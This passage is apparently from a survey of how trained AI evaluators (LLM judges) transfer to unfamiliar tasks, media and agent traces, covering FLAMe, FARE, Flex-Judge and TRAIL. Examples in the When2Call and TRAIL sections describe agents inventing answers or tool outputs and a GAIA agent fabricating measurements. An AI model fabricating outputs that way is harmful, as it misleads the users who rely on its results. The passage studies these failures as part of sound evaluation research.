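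But the template cannot explain every loss. Singh and colleagues used the same judging prompt throughout, so the drops they found on new questions must come from the data. The molecule test also used a familiar type of verdict ("Model A", "Model B" or a tie), although the wording and criteria differed somewhat from the chart prompts. Narrow subject matter is therefore the most likely cause of ChartJudge-2B's loss. Fine-tuning may also have strengthened its biases, since its average rate of errors due to the order or length of answers rose from 63.5% to 79.5% on charts.

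The evidence on size is mixed. Larger versions of JudgeLM did better on PandaLM's questions. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the 24-billion-parameter judges' scores usually fell the most on new questions but were still the highest. For ChartJudge-2B, the effects of size and narrow data cannot be separated, because the 7-billion-parameter model that did well on molecules had not been fine-tuned on charts and might have lost the same ability if it had been.

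None of these studies trained judges of the same size, with the same templates, on both narrow and broad data, so we cannot tell from them how much the range of subjects matters. They also did not test reinforcement learning, which other developers have since used to train judges.

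## Evaluators trained on many tasks at once

In 2021, several groups fine-tuned language models on large mixtures of tasks, each phrased as an instruction, and the models then followed instructions for tasks outside the mixture. This gave researchers a precedent for training evaluators on more varied data to help them handle new domains. The hypothesis is that an evaluator trained on many kinds of judgement will learn to read and apply the criteria. Varied training should discourage shortcuts such as preferring the longer answer, because they work on some tasks and fail on others.

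### FLAMe and its 102 tasks

Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of the hypothesis in *Foundational Autoraters*. They built an evaluator called FLAMe by fine-tuning PaLM-2-24B, an instruction-tuned Google model with 24 billion parameters, on 5.3 million human judgements from 102 tasks. They counted ratings of the same answers for helpfulness and for coherence as two tasks. They wrote instructions for each task by hand and converted all the data to one text format.

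The tests covered 53 further tasks in 12 benchmarks, 11 of which Vu and colleagues class as held out. They also ran PaLM-2-24B on the same tests, so readers can see the effect of the evaluator training.

| Held-out benchmark | What the evaluator judges | PaLM-2-24B | FLAMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummFeedback | Summaries | 13.3 | 48.0 |
| LLM-AggreFact | Whether a document supports a claim | 54.8 | 81.1 |
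| ContrSearch | Continuations of a text | 46.0 | 69.9 |
| RewardBench | Answers on chat, safety, maths and code | 62.9 | 86.0 |
| LitTrans | Literary translations | 62.5 | 67.2 |
| Dipper | Paraphrases | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| CoPoet | Poems | 54.2 | 53.6 |

On the other four, FLAMe gained between four and six points. With at most 256 examples per task, each task's score has a standard error of about three points, so any one of these gains could be due to chance.

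The four gains of more than 20 points are too large for that, but three of them are on material close to the training data. FLAMe was trained on comparisons from the SummFeedback dataset and tested on single ratings from it. About a dozen of the training datasets concern whether a source supports a claim, which is what LLM-AggreFact tests. On RewardBench, the biggest rise was in maths and code (from 45.2% to 94.7%), and the training data included pairs of right and wrong solutions and programs. The exception is ContrSearch, but FLAMe's score there fell from 69.9% to 57.5% after 50 more training steps on four sets of paired answers. So although most of the benchmarks were new datasets for FLAMe, they often covered domains it had already seen in training.

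Vu and colleagues report that FLAMe beat proprietary models such as GPT-4 on eight of the 12 benchmarks, counting the best of three FLAMe versions on each. The basic version led on six. The researchers had tuned the data mixture of one version on RewardBench itself because they could not find a substitute whose progress tracked it; progress on RewardBench correlated only weakly with progress on the other held-out tasks. An evaluator's success in one new domain may therefore be a poor predictor of its success in another.

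### Where FARE's 2.5 million samples come from

FARE, a family of evaluators by Xu and colleagues, applies the same idea to reasoning, code and tool use (sending structured requests to other software). About 1.4 million of its training samples come from existing datasets. Those datasets had few verification tasks and few hard, recent questions, so Xu and colleagues created the rest of the samples in two ways.

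The first, programmatic error injection, starts from a correct output and damages it. Suppose a correct request to a weather service contains `days=3`. A program can change this to `days="three"`, leave out the city or delete a bracket. The correct and damaged requests form a pair to compare or two separate items to verify. Nobody has to grade them, but the errors are limited to the kinds that the evaluator's developers thought of.

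The second, generate-then-grade, starts from a question with a known answer. Twelve models from six families write up to 20 responses to each question. The developers sort the responses by whether they reach the known answer, then turn the correct and incorrect ones into pairs or verification items. Using responses from many models should help the evaluator handle answers from stronger models, which the judges in the study by Singh and colleagues had difficulty with.

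The finished set covers chat, safety, maths, code, tool use and natural-language reasoning. It also includes SWE-Gym and SWERank, two datasets on fixing issues in software projects, so judging repairs on SWE-bench would not be a fully new domain for FARE.

### The rejection-sampling loop

Most evaluator training data has a correct verdict for each item but no written critique to learn from. Developers often take critiques from a stronger model or use reinforcement learning, which is expensive at this scale. Xu and colleagues instead have the evaluator write its own critiques and train it on those that lead to the correct verdict. Write π_θt for the evaluator after t rounds, where θt stands for its weights. Each round works as follows:

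1. Take a batch of unused samples (50,000 for FARE-8B and 250,000 for FARE-20B), with the five types of task in the same proportions as in the whole set.
2. Have π_θt judge each sample four times, with enough randomness for the critiques to differ.
3. Compare the verdicts with the correct one. Keep one correct response at random, and discard the sample if all four are wrong.
4. Remove the critique from a fixed share of the kept responses (40% for FARE-8B and 60% for FARE-20B), so that the evaluator also learns to give a verdict directly.
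5. Sort the samples from easy (four correct verdicts) to hard (one).
6. Fine-tune the evaluator on them in this order, then return to step 1 with the new weights.

The update in step 6 chooses the weights that make the kept responses y most probable given their inputs x, where D_t is the set of kept samples:

θ_{t+1} = arg max_θ Σ_{(x,y)∈D_t} log π_θ(y | x)

The filter in step 3 checks only the verdict. An evaluator that guesses on a pairwise comparison has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of being right at least once in four tries, so some critiques with bad reasoning will get through. The filter is much stricter for step-level checking, because guessing rarely finds the faulty step in a long solution. The sorting in step 5 matters mainly for step-level checking. Without it, FARE-8B's score on finding faulty steps fell from 58.0 to 53.4 in one comparison, while its pairwise average barely changed.

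### What the training added

The table compares each FARE model with the model it started from. FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. FARE-8B started from the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, after a first round of fine-tuning on another model's outputs. The first three benchmarks marked with an asterisk use consistent accuracy, where guessing scores 25%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 8B start | FARE-8B | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B |
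|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench* | Pairs of answers on reasoning, maths and code | 48.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench* | Pairs on more varied reasoning | 40.6 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 57.1 |
| When2Call* | Pairs on tool use | 59.7 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
| PPE Correctness | Pairs with objectively correct answers | 60.5 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| RM-Bench | Pairs with subtle errors and misleading style | 78.1 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
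| ProcessBench | Finding the faulty step in maths | 38.3 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 |
| VerifyBench | Matching an answer to a reference | 92.5 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 95.0 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | The same, with harder cases | 72.6 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 85.1 |

Both models improved on their starting models on every benchmark. However, FARE-8B's starting model was weaker than the standard chat version of Qwen3-8B, which makes its gains look larger. FARE-8B scored slightly lower than the chat version on PPE Correctness, RM-Bench and VerifyBench.

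The largest gains were on ProcessBench and When2Call, and FARE had training data made for both kinds of judgement. The pattern was similar when evaluators chose the best of ten answers. MATH, a set of competition problems, was one source of FARE's training questions. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers to MATH, gpt-oss-20B achieved 18% of the improvement that perfect choices would bring, and FARE-20B achieved 87% with the same prompt. The share rose less on two sets that Xu and colleagues do not list as sources, from 22% to 42% on CHAMP (also competition maths) and from 30% to 38% on BigCodeBench (programming).

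Some of the improvement may come from learning to ignore the order of the answers, a skill that is useful in any domain. Gains were larger on the three pairwise benchmarks that show each pair in both orders than on the two that show it once. Averaged over all five, FARE-20B gave the same verdict in both orders 82.9% of the time, up from 77.8% for gpt-oss-20B. Xu and colleagues found that this consistency rose steadily with the amount of training data. But they did not hold out a whole domain from training, so the experiment cannot show how far the skill carries over to unseen domains.

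### When2Call and an evaluator that did no better than guessing

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether a language model correctly chooses when to use a tool. Each question comes with four possible responses: calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, saying that the available tools cannot help, and answering directly. For example, a user might ask for a student's grades when the only tool retrieves general student records. Every question needs a tool, so the direct answer is always made up and wrong.

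Xu and colleagues built a 900-pair test for evaluators from 300 of these questions by pairing each correct response with each of the three wrong ones. The results look very different from those on other benchmarks.

| Evaluator | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atla Selene (8B) | 21.1 | 71.9 | 56.0 |
| RM-R1-32B | 54.3 | 81.5 | 23.9 |
| FARE-8B | 55.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, no evaluator training | 59.4 | 89.9 | 61.3 |
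| GPT-5, no evaluator training | 84.9 | 93.8 | 75.8 |
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 25 |

RM-R1-32B scores close to FARE-8B on the first two benchmarks but 56 points lower on When2Call, where its 23.89% is slightly below chance. It scores 33 points higher than Atla Selene, another specialised evaluator, on JudgeBench but 32 points lower on When2Call.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained RM-R1 using reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for choosing the better answer and −1 otherwise. The data consisted of general preferences, code and maths, and they list no separate tool-use dataset. The prompt tells the evaluator to label each question as "Chat" or "Reasoning". For chat questions it writes its own criteria, and for reasoning questions it first solves the problem itself. Solving the problem first suits When2Call badly, because nobody can solve the questions without the right tool and enough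 information. An evaluator trained to reward helpful answers might also prefer a confident, made-up answer to one that admits the tools cannot help.

Such a preference can change the score considerably, because one third of the 900 pairs set the correct response against a direct answer. An evaluator that guesses on the other pairs would score 50% if it always rejected direct answers and about 17% if it always preferred them. RM-R1's 14-billion-parameter version scored 19.9%, which fits a preference for direct answers. That score would also fit an evaluator that mostly chooses by the order of the answers, and Xu and colleagues do not report which kind of error was more common.

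RM-R1's result is good evidence that an evaluator can do well on chat, maths and code and still fail in a domain it was not trained on. It does not show that evaluator training caused the failure, because there is no When2Call score for the model RM-R1 started from.

FARE-8B's score of 80.3% is not evidence of how it performs on an unseen domain, because Xu and colleagues list "When2Call Preference Pairs" among FARE's training data. Ross and colleagues produced both that set and the test with the same procedure and used the same language model to write the responses, although the original questions came from different collections. The direct answer is never correct in either set, so an evaluator can learn during training to reject it without reading the tool descriptions.

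FARE's results without a critique suggest that it learned at least some patterns of this kind. When FARE-20B gave its verdict without reasoning, its When2Call score rose from 76.7% to 89.1%, while its scores on the other four pairwise benchmarks and ProcessBench all fell by 2 to 11 points. Reasoning should help an evaluator judge whether a tool fits, unless the form of the response already reveals the answer.

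Training on matching data still helps a developer who knows the domain in advance. Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on their preference set, which raised its own accuracy in choosing among the four responses from 49% to 70%, a gain about as large as FARE-8B's as a judge.

### FARE-Code and the judging of test cases

Judging test cases for programs is closer to a new task for FARE. In *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator is given a programming problem and two test cases, each with an input and an expected output. For example, if the problem asks for the largest sum of two neighbouring numbers, one test case might correctly expect 5 for the list 3, 1, 4, while the other expects 8 for 2, 2, 7, where the answer is 9. The evaluator sees no program or error message, so it has to work out the answers itself. Jiang and colleagues found this harder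 for evaluators than judging new programs or repairs.

On these test cases, FARE-20B scored 11.7 points higher than gpt-oss-20B in consistent accuracy. Xu and colleagues made FARE-Code by training FARE-20B further on 15,000 pairs from AceCoder, a collection of good and bad programs, and it gained another 10.5 points. They describe the combined gain as a 65% improvement, which implies that gpt-oss-20B scored about 34% and FARE-Code about 56%.

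FARE's listed sources include code but no test-case judgements, so the first gain looks like real transfer to a new task within a familiar domain. The second gain also came from judging programs rather than test cases, but FARE-Code still failed on more than 40% of pairs.

Other evaluators did not transfer as well. AceCodeRM-32B was trained on 89,000 pairs from AceCoder to give each program a score. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, it chose the right test case 56.6% of the time, where guessing scores 50%. RM-R1-32B scored 58.2%, below the 66.4% of the model it was trained from. It also did worse than that model on new programs and repairs, although its training had included 8,000 pairs of code samples. Jiang and colleagues used RM-R1's own prompt for RM-R1-32B and a general one for the starting model, so the training may not explain the whole drop.

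### Tests that hold out a whole domain

A direct test of generalisation leaves one domain out of training and measures the evaluator's accuracy on it. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) applies this test to PolicyGuard-4B, a small evaluator that reads a policy and the record of a web agent's actions and decides whether the agent complied. Its developers trained it on four domains at a time and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy on the unseen domain averaged 90.8%, only two or three points lower than on the training domains.

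This is the best transfer result among these studies, but the change in domain was fairly mild, since the evaluator made the same kind of judgement throughout and was given the relevant policy. The developers argue that such a small drop is evidence against reliance on superficial patterns in their synthetic data. It is evidence against reliance on patterns specific to one domain, but the test would not detect reliance on patterns common to all five domains.

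Broad training can also make an evaluator worse outside its training domains. *RM-OPD* (2026) compares two ways to train an evaluator on three domains: applying reinforcement learning to all three at once, or training a specialist for each and then teaching a single model to imitate the specialists. On ordinary chat comparisons, outside those domains, the untrained model scored 59.4%, the model trained on all three at once scored 58.1%, and the model that imitated the specialists scored 61.0%. The training method therefore mattered more than simply including several domains, and even the better method added less than two points. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an evaluator fine-tuned on several tasks at once also scored below its untrained baseline on a held-out safety test.

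An evaluator can also do well on new benchmarks without millions of training samples. *OpenReward* (2025) reports that an evaluator trained on only 27,000 examples beat RM-R1 on benchmarks outside its training data. Its developers suggest that judging long, knowledge-heavy answers taught it to make finer distinctions. If so, the difficulty of the training judgements may matter as well as their range.

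The clearest evidence that training on more tasks does not help evaluators generalise to new ones comes from *Divergent Paths* (2026), which varies the training pool directly. The study trains a system to predict whether an agent succeeded, based on the record of its actions. Training on records from two agent models instead of one raised the average AUC on an unseen model from 0.795 to 0.835, close to the 0.86 for familiar models. Since all the models had attempted the same tasks, the gain must come from the variety of models. On an unseen benchmark, however, the trained system did no better than the same text encoder without this training, no matter how many other benchmarks were in the pool. Training on all the benchmarks together did match training on each one separately, so a single system could cover many known domains.

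This system compares numerical representations of the records instead of writing a critique, so a language model that can read new criteria might transfer better. For now, some developers plan to use labels from each new domain. *JudgePanel* (2026) recommends that users collect 200 to 500 human-labelled samples, generate critiques that fit those labels, and use the critiques to fine-tune a small set of added weights.

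## Judges moved between media and answer formats

An evaluator trained on many tasks may have seen only one medium or learned only one way to answer. In one experiment, judges trained to rate single images had to choose between two images. In a second, a judge trained only on text graded images, video, audio and answers about molecules. The underlying models could already process these media, so only the comparing was new in the first experiment and only the judging was new in the second.

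### From single images to pairs

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues trained judges on about 33,500 labelled examples from six datasets. The judges learned to decide whether an image matches its description, is safe, or looks natural, plausible and technically sound. Every example had one image and a binary label such as "Safe" or "Unsafe". All the judges started from Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model that reads images and text.

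The supervised judge's prompt asked for a single word and no explanation, and training raised the probability of the right word.

The other judge, MT-RL-Judge, learned by reinforcement learning. It had to write out its reasoning and then give a verdict in a set format. For each example it produced 20 responses, and each response earned a reward:

R_total = (1 − α) · R_acc + α · R_for

R_acc is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not. R_for is 1 if the response follows the format and 0 if not, and α sets how much the format counts. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response with the others for the same example. In its standard form, response i has the advantage

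A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is its reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose α is 0.1, all 20 responses follow the format and 15 reach the right verdict. The right ones earn 1 and the wrong ones 0.1, so their advantages are about +0.58 and −1.73. If all 20 earn the same reward, the judge learns nothing from the example. As with FARE's filter, the quality of the reasoning does not count.

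Wu and colleagues then tested the judges on *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that none of the judges had trained on. It contains pairs of images in which one fits a description better or is safer. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers. Guessing would score about 50.

| Judge | Six training tasks (average) | MJ-Bench, fit to description | MJ-Bench, safety |
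|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, untrained as a judge | 67.3 | 59.41 | 73.07 |
| Supervised judge | 79.9 | 55.82 | 49.40 |
| MT-RL-Judge | 79.7 | 60.59 | 82.23 |

The in-domain results did not predict how the two trained judges would perform on safety pairs. In-domain, they were level on average, and the supervised judge was better at judging the safety of single images (89.5 against 85.2). On safety pairs, the supervised judge did no better than guessing and scored 24 points below the model it started from, while MT-RL-Judge gained nine points.

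MT-RL-Judge scored only 1.2 points higher than the untrained model on fit to description. MJ-Bench originally had 724 pairs for this test, which gives each score a standard error of nearly two points, so the gain could be due to chance. Some of the images may also have been in its training data, because Chen and colleagues drew part of these pairs from the ImageReward collection, which also supplied one of the six training sets. The evidence that MT-RL-Judge improved on an unfamiliar format therefore rests on the safety pairs.

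### Failing the format and failing the task

The supervised judge's score of 49.4 could mean that it had lost the ability to recognise unsafe images in pairs, or that it still recognised them but could not express this as a choice between two. Its high score on single images makes the second explanation plausible, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the judge had overfitted to the single-image format. However, they do not report the checks that would distinguish the two explanations.

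Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, devised such a check for models that solve puzzles. They trained a model to push boxes around a grid with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When new instructions renamed the moves 1 to 4, its success rate fell from 98% to zero. When the researchers kept the new instructions but scored the answers by the old names, the success rate was 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles but was not following the new instructions.

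The simplest check is to count how many of a judge's answers contain a usable verdict and measure accuracy on those alone. A stronger check is to show the supervised judge each image of a pair separately, using the prompt it was trained on, and compare the probabilities it gives to "Unsafe". If the judge then reliably identifies the safer image, its difficulty was with the format. Scoring each answer separately similarly helped the text judge Prometheus.

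Researchers also need to show each pair in both orders. Chen and colleagues found that InternVL-Chat, an open model, scored 75.8% at judging which image better fit a description when the better image came first, and 34.8% when it came second. If the order is random, a judge with a strong preference for one position will score close to 50% even if it can tell the images apart.

Developers can also train a judge to be consistent across formats. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng et al., 2026) used GRPO to reward a judge when its scores for single answers were consistent with its choices between them. Without this stage, the judge's agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test fell from 76.8% to 74.5%. The effect is modest, and the test used text rather than images.

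### A text-trained judge for images and video

*Flex-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) faced a larger change because its judge training contained no images, only 1,000 written judgements of text answers. Ko, Kim and colleagues took questions and answers from JudgeLM's training data and had JudgeLRM-7B, a text judge trained by reinforcement learning, write its reasoning and scores. They kept judgements whose scores matched those already in the dataset and favoured the ones with long reasoning. Half of the final set rated one answer and half compared two. They also converted some scores from a ten-point scale to a five-point one so that the judge would learn to follow more than one format.

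They fine-tuned two open models with 7 billion parameters on this set in about an hour and a half, using two graphics processors. Flex-VL is based on Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images and video, and Flex-Omni is based on Qwen2.5-Omni, which also takes audio. The table compares Flex-VL with Qwen2.5-VL, commercial models, and LLaVA-Critic-7B, which was trained on 113,000 image-text judgements.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Flex-VL-7B | LLaVA-Critic-7B | Commercial model |
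|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM-as-a-Judge, single scores (correlation with people) | 0.165 | 0.332 | 0.314 | 0.424 (GPT-4V) |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge, pairs with ties allowed (%) | 42.3 | 53.8 | 55.6 | 53.8 (GPT-4V) |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge, rankings (distance from people's, lower is better) | 0.585 | 0.426 | 0.565 | 0.361 (GPT-4V) |
| VL-RewardBench, pairs (%) | 36.3 | 48.6 | 43.7 | 65.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GenAI-Bench, generated images (%) | 31.9 | 43.3 | – | 45.6 (GPT-4o) |
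| GenAI-Bench, edited images (%) | 38.6 | 47.4 | – | 53.5 (GPT-4o) |
| GenAI-Bench, video (%) | 37.6 | 44.8 | – | 48.5 (GPT-4o) |

Flex-VL improved on its starting model in every row. The ranking results are especially informative because the training set had no examples that required ordering more than two answers. But on VL-RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50%, Flex-VL only rose from well below that level to just under it. It clearly beat guessing only on the reasoning questions, where it scored 62.9%.

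Flex-VL's higher score than GPT-4o on MJ-Bench's safety pairs is also misleading, because GPT-4o often gave both images the same rating. When ties counted as errors, Flex-VL scored 57.5% and GPT-4o 35.3%. With ties left out, Flex-VL scored 66.9% and GPT-4o 100%.

Training on images still helps much more than training on text. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 200,000 preferences from datasets for models that read images. Their basic judge averaged 75.6% across the three categories of VL-RewardBench, compared with 50.8% for Flex-VL and 39.7% for the untrained model. The comparison is rough because the benchmark changed after Ko and colleagues ran their tests, but it suggests that training on text achieved less than a third of the gain from training on images.

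More training text did not close the gap. As Ko and colleagues enlarged the training set, scores on text judging rose but scores on MLLM-as-a-Judge and MJ-Bench fell, so they kept the set at 1,000. Because they chose this size using labelled items from those two target benchmarks, the results on them are not strictly zero-shot. *MSRL* (2026) used far more text, about a million preferences, while keeping the image-reading parts of the model fixed. Training then continued with captions and images, so the finished judge was not trained on text alone.

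### Weaker evidence from audio and molecules

In the audio tests, Flex-Omni rated the quality of recorded speech and how alike two voices sounded. The table gives the correlation between each system's scores and human ratings.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Flex-Omni-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Best model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA (speech quality) | 0.210 | 0.545 | 0.408 | 0.894 |
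| BVCC (speech quality) | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.044 | 0.899 |
| SOMOS (speech quality) | 0.074 | 0.150 | 0.119 | 0.687 |
| VoxSim (voice similarity) | 0.211 | 0.271 | 0.451 | 0.835 |

Ko and colleagues write that Flex-Omni outperformed even Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it did not do so on voice similarity. On BVCC and SOMOS, both systems' scores correlated too weakly with human ratings to be of much use. Only the NISQA results show substantial transfer. Learning to explain preferences between text answers may not help a judge much when it has to detect a slight distortion in audio.

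For molecules, Ko and colleagues started from Mol-LLaMA, a language model with added components that read molecular structures. They fine-tuned the language part on the same 1,000 text judgements and reattached the other components. Mol-LLaMA correctly predicted whether molecules pass easily through an artificial membrane 63.6% of the time. When the new judge chose the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose to 68.9%. Choosing at random would bring no gain on average, so the judge's scores contained some information. A majority vote among the 16 answers might also have helped, but they do not report one.

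They then trained Mol-LLaMA on 4,253 of the judge's preferences, which raised its accuracy to 76.4%. Each pair consisted of one response generated with less randomness and one with more, and they kept only pairs in which the judge preferred the less random response. Training on pairs in which the less random response is always marked as preferred, without consulting the judge, would show how much the judge contributed.

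One of the paper's examples gives reason for doubt. The judge gave nine out of ten to an answer that wrongly identified a molecule as a relative of the opioid fentanyl. The other answer described naphthalene groups, and the molecule's chemical name confirms that this is at least partly right. The judge gave that answer four, partly because such groups are unusual in opioids. It had accepted the first answer's mistake instead of checking it against the molecule.

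### Whether written reasoning explains the transfer

Ko and colleagues argue that written reasons contain general rules for judging, which a model can apply to any medium it understands. They tested this by training another version of each judge to give its verdict first and its reasoning afterwards. The results for Flex-VL were:

| Test | Untrained | Verdict first | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
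| MLLM-as-a-Judge, single scores | 0.165 | 0.290 | 0.332 |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge, pairs (%) | 42.3 | 52.1 | 53.8 |
| VL-RewardBench (%) | 36.3 | 39.3 | 48.6 |
| MJ-Bench, safety, ties as errors (%) | – | 28.4 | 57.5 |

The verdict-first version achieved at least three quarters of the improvement on MLLM-as-a-Judge, but only about a quarter on VL-RewardBench. Reasoning before the verdict therefore helps, but how much varies widely by benchmark. The large difference on MJ-Bench may partly reflect fewer ties. Because both versions learned from the reasoning text, the comparison doesn't establish whether that text was needed.

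Varied formats are another possible cause. Ko and colleagues report that judges trained without the converted scores and single ratings often failed to follow instructions in new set-ups. Lin and colleagues used box puzzles to separate the effects of varied formats and written reasoning. A model trained with varied names for the moves but no reasoning solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar names, while one trained with reasoning but fixed names solved 22% to 80%. On the hardest puzzles, which kept the usual names, the success rate was 28% with reasoning alone and 9% with varied names alone. Combining the two gave 97% to 100% on unfamiliar names and 40% on the hardest puzzles. If judging works similarly, varied formats help a judge follow new instructions and reasoning helps with difficult cases.

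Reasoning can also make a judge worse. Zhang and colleagues used supervised training on the same image data to build two judges, one that wrote out its reasoning and one that answered only "1" or "2". The reasoning judge scored lower on VL-RewardBench (64.1% against 73.1%) and on Multimodal RewardBench overall (68.3% against 71.2%). Reinforcement learning then raised the reasoning judge's scores to 71.4% and 76.8%. Because both judges had trained on image preferences, these results concern the value of reasoning rather than transfer to a new medium.

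### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for MT-RL-Judge's success on pairs, arguing that it leads a model to learn the logic of the task, while supervised training encourages it to copy surface patterns. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the judges also differed in whether they wrote any reasoning. Flex-Judge shows that supervised judges can transfer, although its training text came from a judge that had been trained with reinforcement learning. In the study by Singh and colleagues, supervised training usually produced the smallest drop on new questions.

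The amount of training material also differed. MT-RL-Judge learned from 20 reasoned responses per example, while the supervised judge learned from a single word. This difference can matter. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on reasoning in other subjects. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct solution per question did less well, but it caught up when the researchers supplied as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, including ones with wrong final answers. With solutions from a suitable mix of two models, supervised training did better than reinforcement learning.

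Lin and colleagues likewise found that on unfamiliar move names, supervised training with varied names and written reasoning beat reinforcement learning, which reached 55% to 76%. Neither study trained judges, but both undermine the claim that supervised training is inherently worse at generalising.

A fairer test would train a supervised judge on MT-RL-Judge's six tasks, using the same number of reasoned responses, and then give both judges the MJ-Bench pairs in both orders. If the supervised judge also scored about 82 on safety, the written reasoning and extra training material would be enough to explain the transfer. If it still fell to about 50, the case that reinforcement learning caused the transfer would be much stronger.

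## Judges of agent traces moved from web research to SWE-bench

An agent trace records every message, tool call and result from an agent's attempt at a task. It can run to hundreds of thousands of words, so a judge of traces has much more to read than a judge comparing two answers or images. It also has to find where the agent went wrong and name the mistake, which is a different kind of verdict. Researchers at Snowflake, a data company, report that their trace judges carry over from web research to "entirely unseen domains", which they tested using SWE-bench. Checking this requires traces from both domains in which people have labelled the errors.

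### TRAIL's two kinds of trace

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 agent traces, in which expert annotators marked 841 errors. Of these traces, 117 come from GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions that an AI assistant can answer only by searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The other 31 come from SWE-bench Lite.

On GAIA, a manager agent plans and hands the searching to a second agent, with both running on OpenAI's o3-mini. On SWE-bench, a single agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes Python code to explore the repository and produce a patch. Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent constraints, such as limits on output length, to cause more mistakes.

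Each trace consists of spans, single units of activity such as a call to a language model or a tool. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging went through the spans in order and recorded the span, category, evidence and impact of every error. The three groups of categories, which contain more than 20 categories between them, are reasoning (such as inventing a tool's output), planning and coordination (such as drifting from the goal), and system execution (such as a service that times out). Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the errors.

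In one SWE-bench trace, the agent treated a string containing the repository's file list as a list of lines, so it printed the first 20 characters, one per line, instead of the first 20 entries. The annotators marked this as a low-impact formatting error. The agent then concluded, without looking further, that the variable did not contain the file paths it expected, and the annotators marked that conclusion as a high-impact hallucination.

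The labels describe the agent's conduct. Judging the patch is a separate task, because a trace with several errors can still end in a working patch.

### Why single judges did worse on the coding traces

Deshpande and colleagues gave eight language models the full traces and asked them to list the errors. The strictest measure is joint accuracy, which requires the right span and the right category for each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on GAIA and 5.0% on SWE-bench. Three of the eight models could not process the SWE-bench traces.

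The judge's scores of 18.3% on GAIA and 5.0% on SWE-bench are both zero-shot. Nobody had fitted the judge to GAIA, and the prompt was the same for both sets, with the list of categories and an invented example about the wind speed in Paris. The drop is therefore not evidence of failed transfer, and it has several possible causes. The SWE-bench traces average about 617,000 tokens, compared with 287,000 for GAIA, and have about four times as many spans. They also come from a different agent, with a different mix of errors.

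Later results suggest that length matters most. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, repeated the test with newer models, again giving each one the whole trace. The table separates the two skills that joint accuracy combines. Category F1 measures whether the judge names the right kinds of error, and location accuracy measures whether it points to the right spans. All figures are percentages.

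| Single judge | Category F1, GAIA | Category F1, SWE-bench | Location, GAIA | Location, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.4 | 50.4 | 29.2 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.2 | 41.0 | 33.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.8 | 33.0 | 25.9 | 7.2 |

All three models identified the categories of error better on the coding traces than on the web-research traces, but were much worse at locating the errors. If software repair had been too unfamiliar for these judges, their category scores should have fallen too. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets contain different proportions of each category and each model skipped between 23% and 29% of the SWE-bench traces as too long.

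### Judging one span at a time

Madvil and colleagues at Deepchecks, an evaluation software company, avoid the length problem with a two-part framework that splits up the trace.

The first works from the bottom up. A judge looks at one span at a time, sometimes with neighbouring spans for context. It scores each call to a language model from 1 to 5 on whether the output follows instructions and whether the reasoning is sound, and it scores each tool call on whether it achieved its purpose. A span fails if a score falls below a set threshold, and by default a failed span also fails the larger step that contains it.

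The second part works from the top down, scoring the agent as a whole on whether it kept to its plan, used the right tools, avoided needless repetition and answered the full question. This catches errors that no single span reveals. In one GAIA trace, the agent had to find two measurements in a YouTube video and eventually made them up. The top-down scores exposed the poor searching and repeated failed calls, while the bottom-up scores exposed a badly formed tool call.

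Another language model then translates the failures into TRAIL's categories so the researchers can compare them with the labels. The resulting joint accuracy is far higher than any earlier score they list.

| System | Joint accuracy, GAIA | Joint accuracy, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single judge | 18.3 | 5.0 |
| AgentCompass, an earlier multi-stage system | 23.9 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4, single judge | 14.6 | 1.4 |
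| GPT-5.4 inside the framework | 61.6 | 63.8 |

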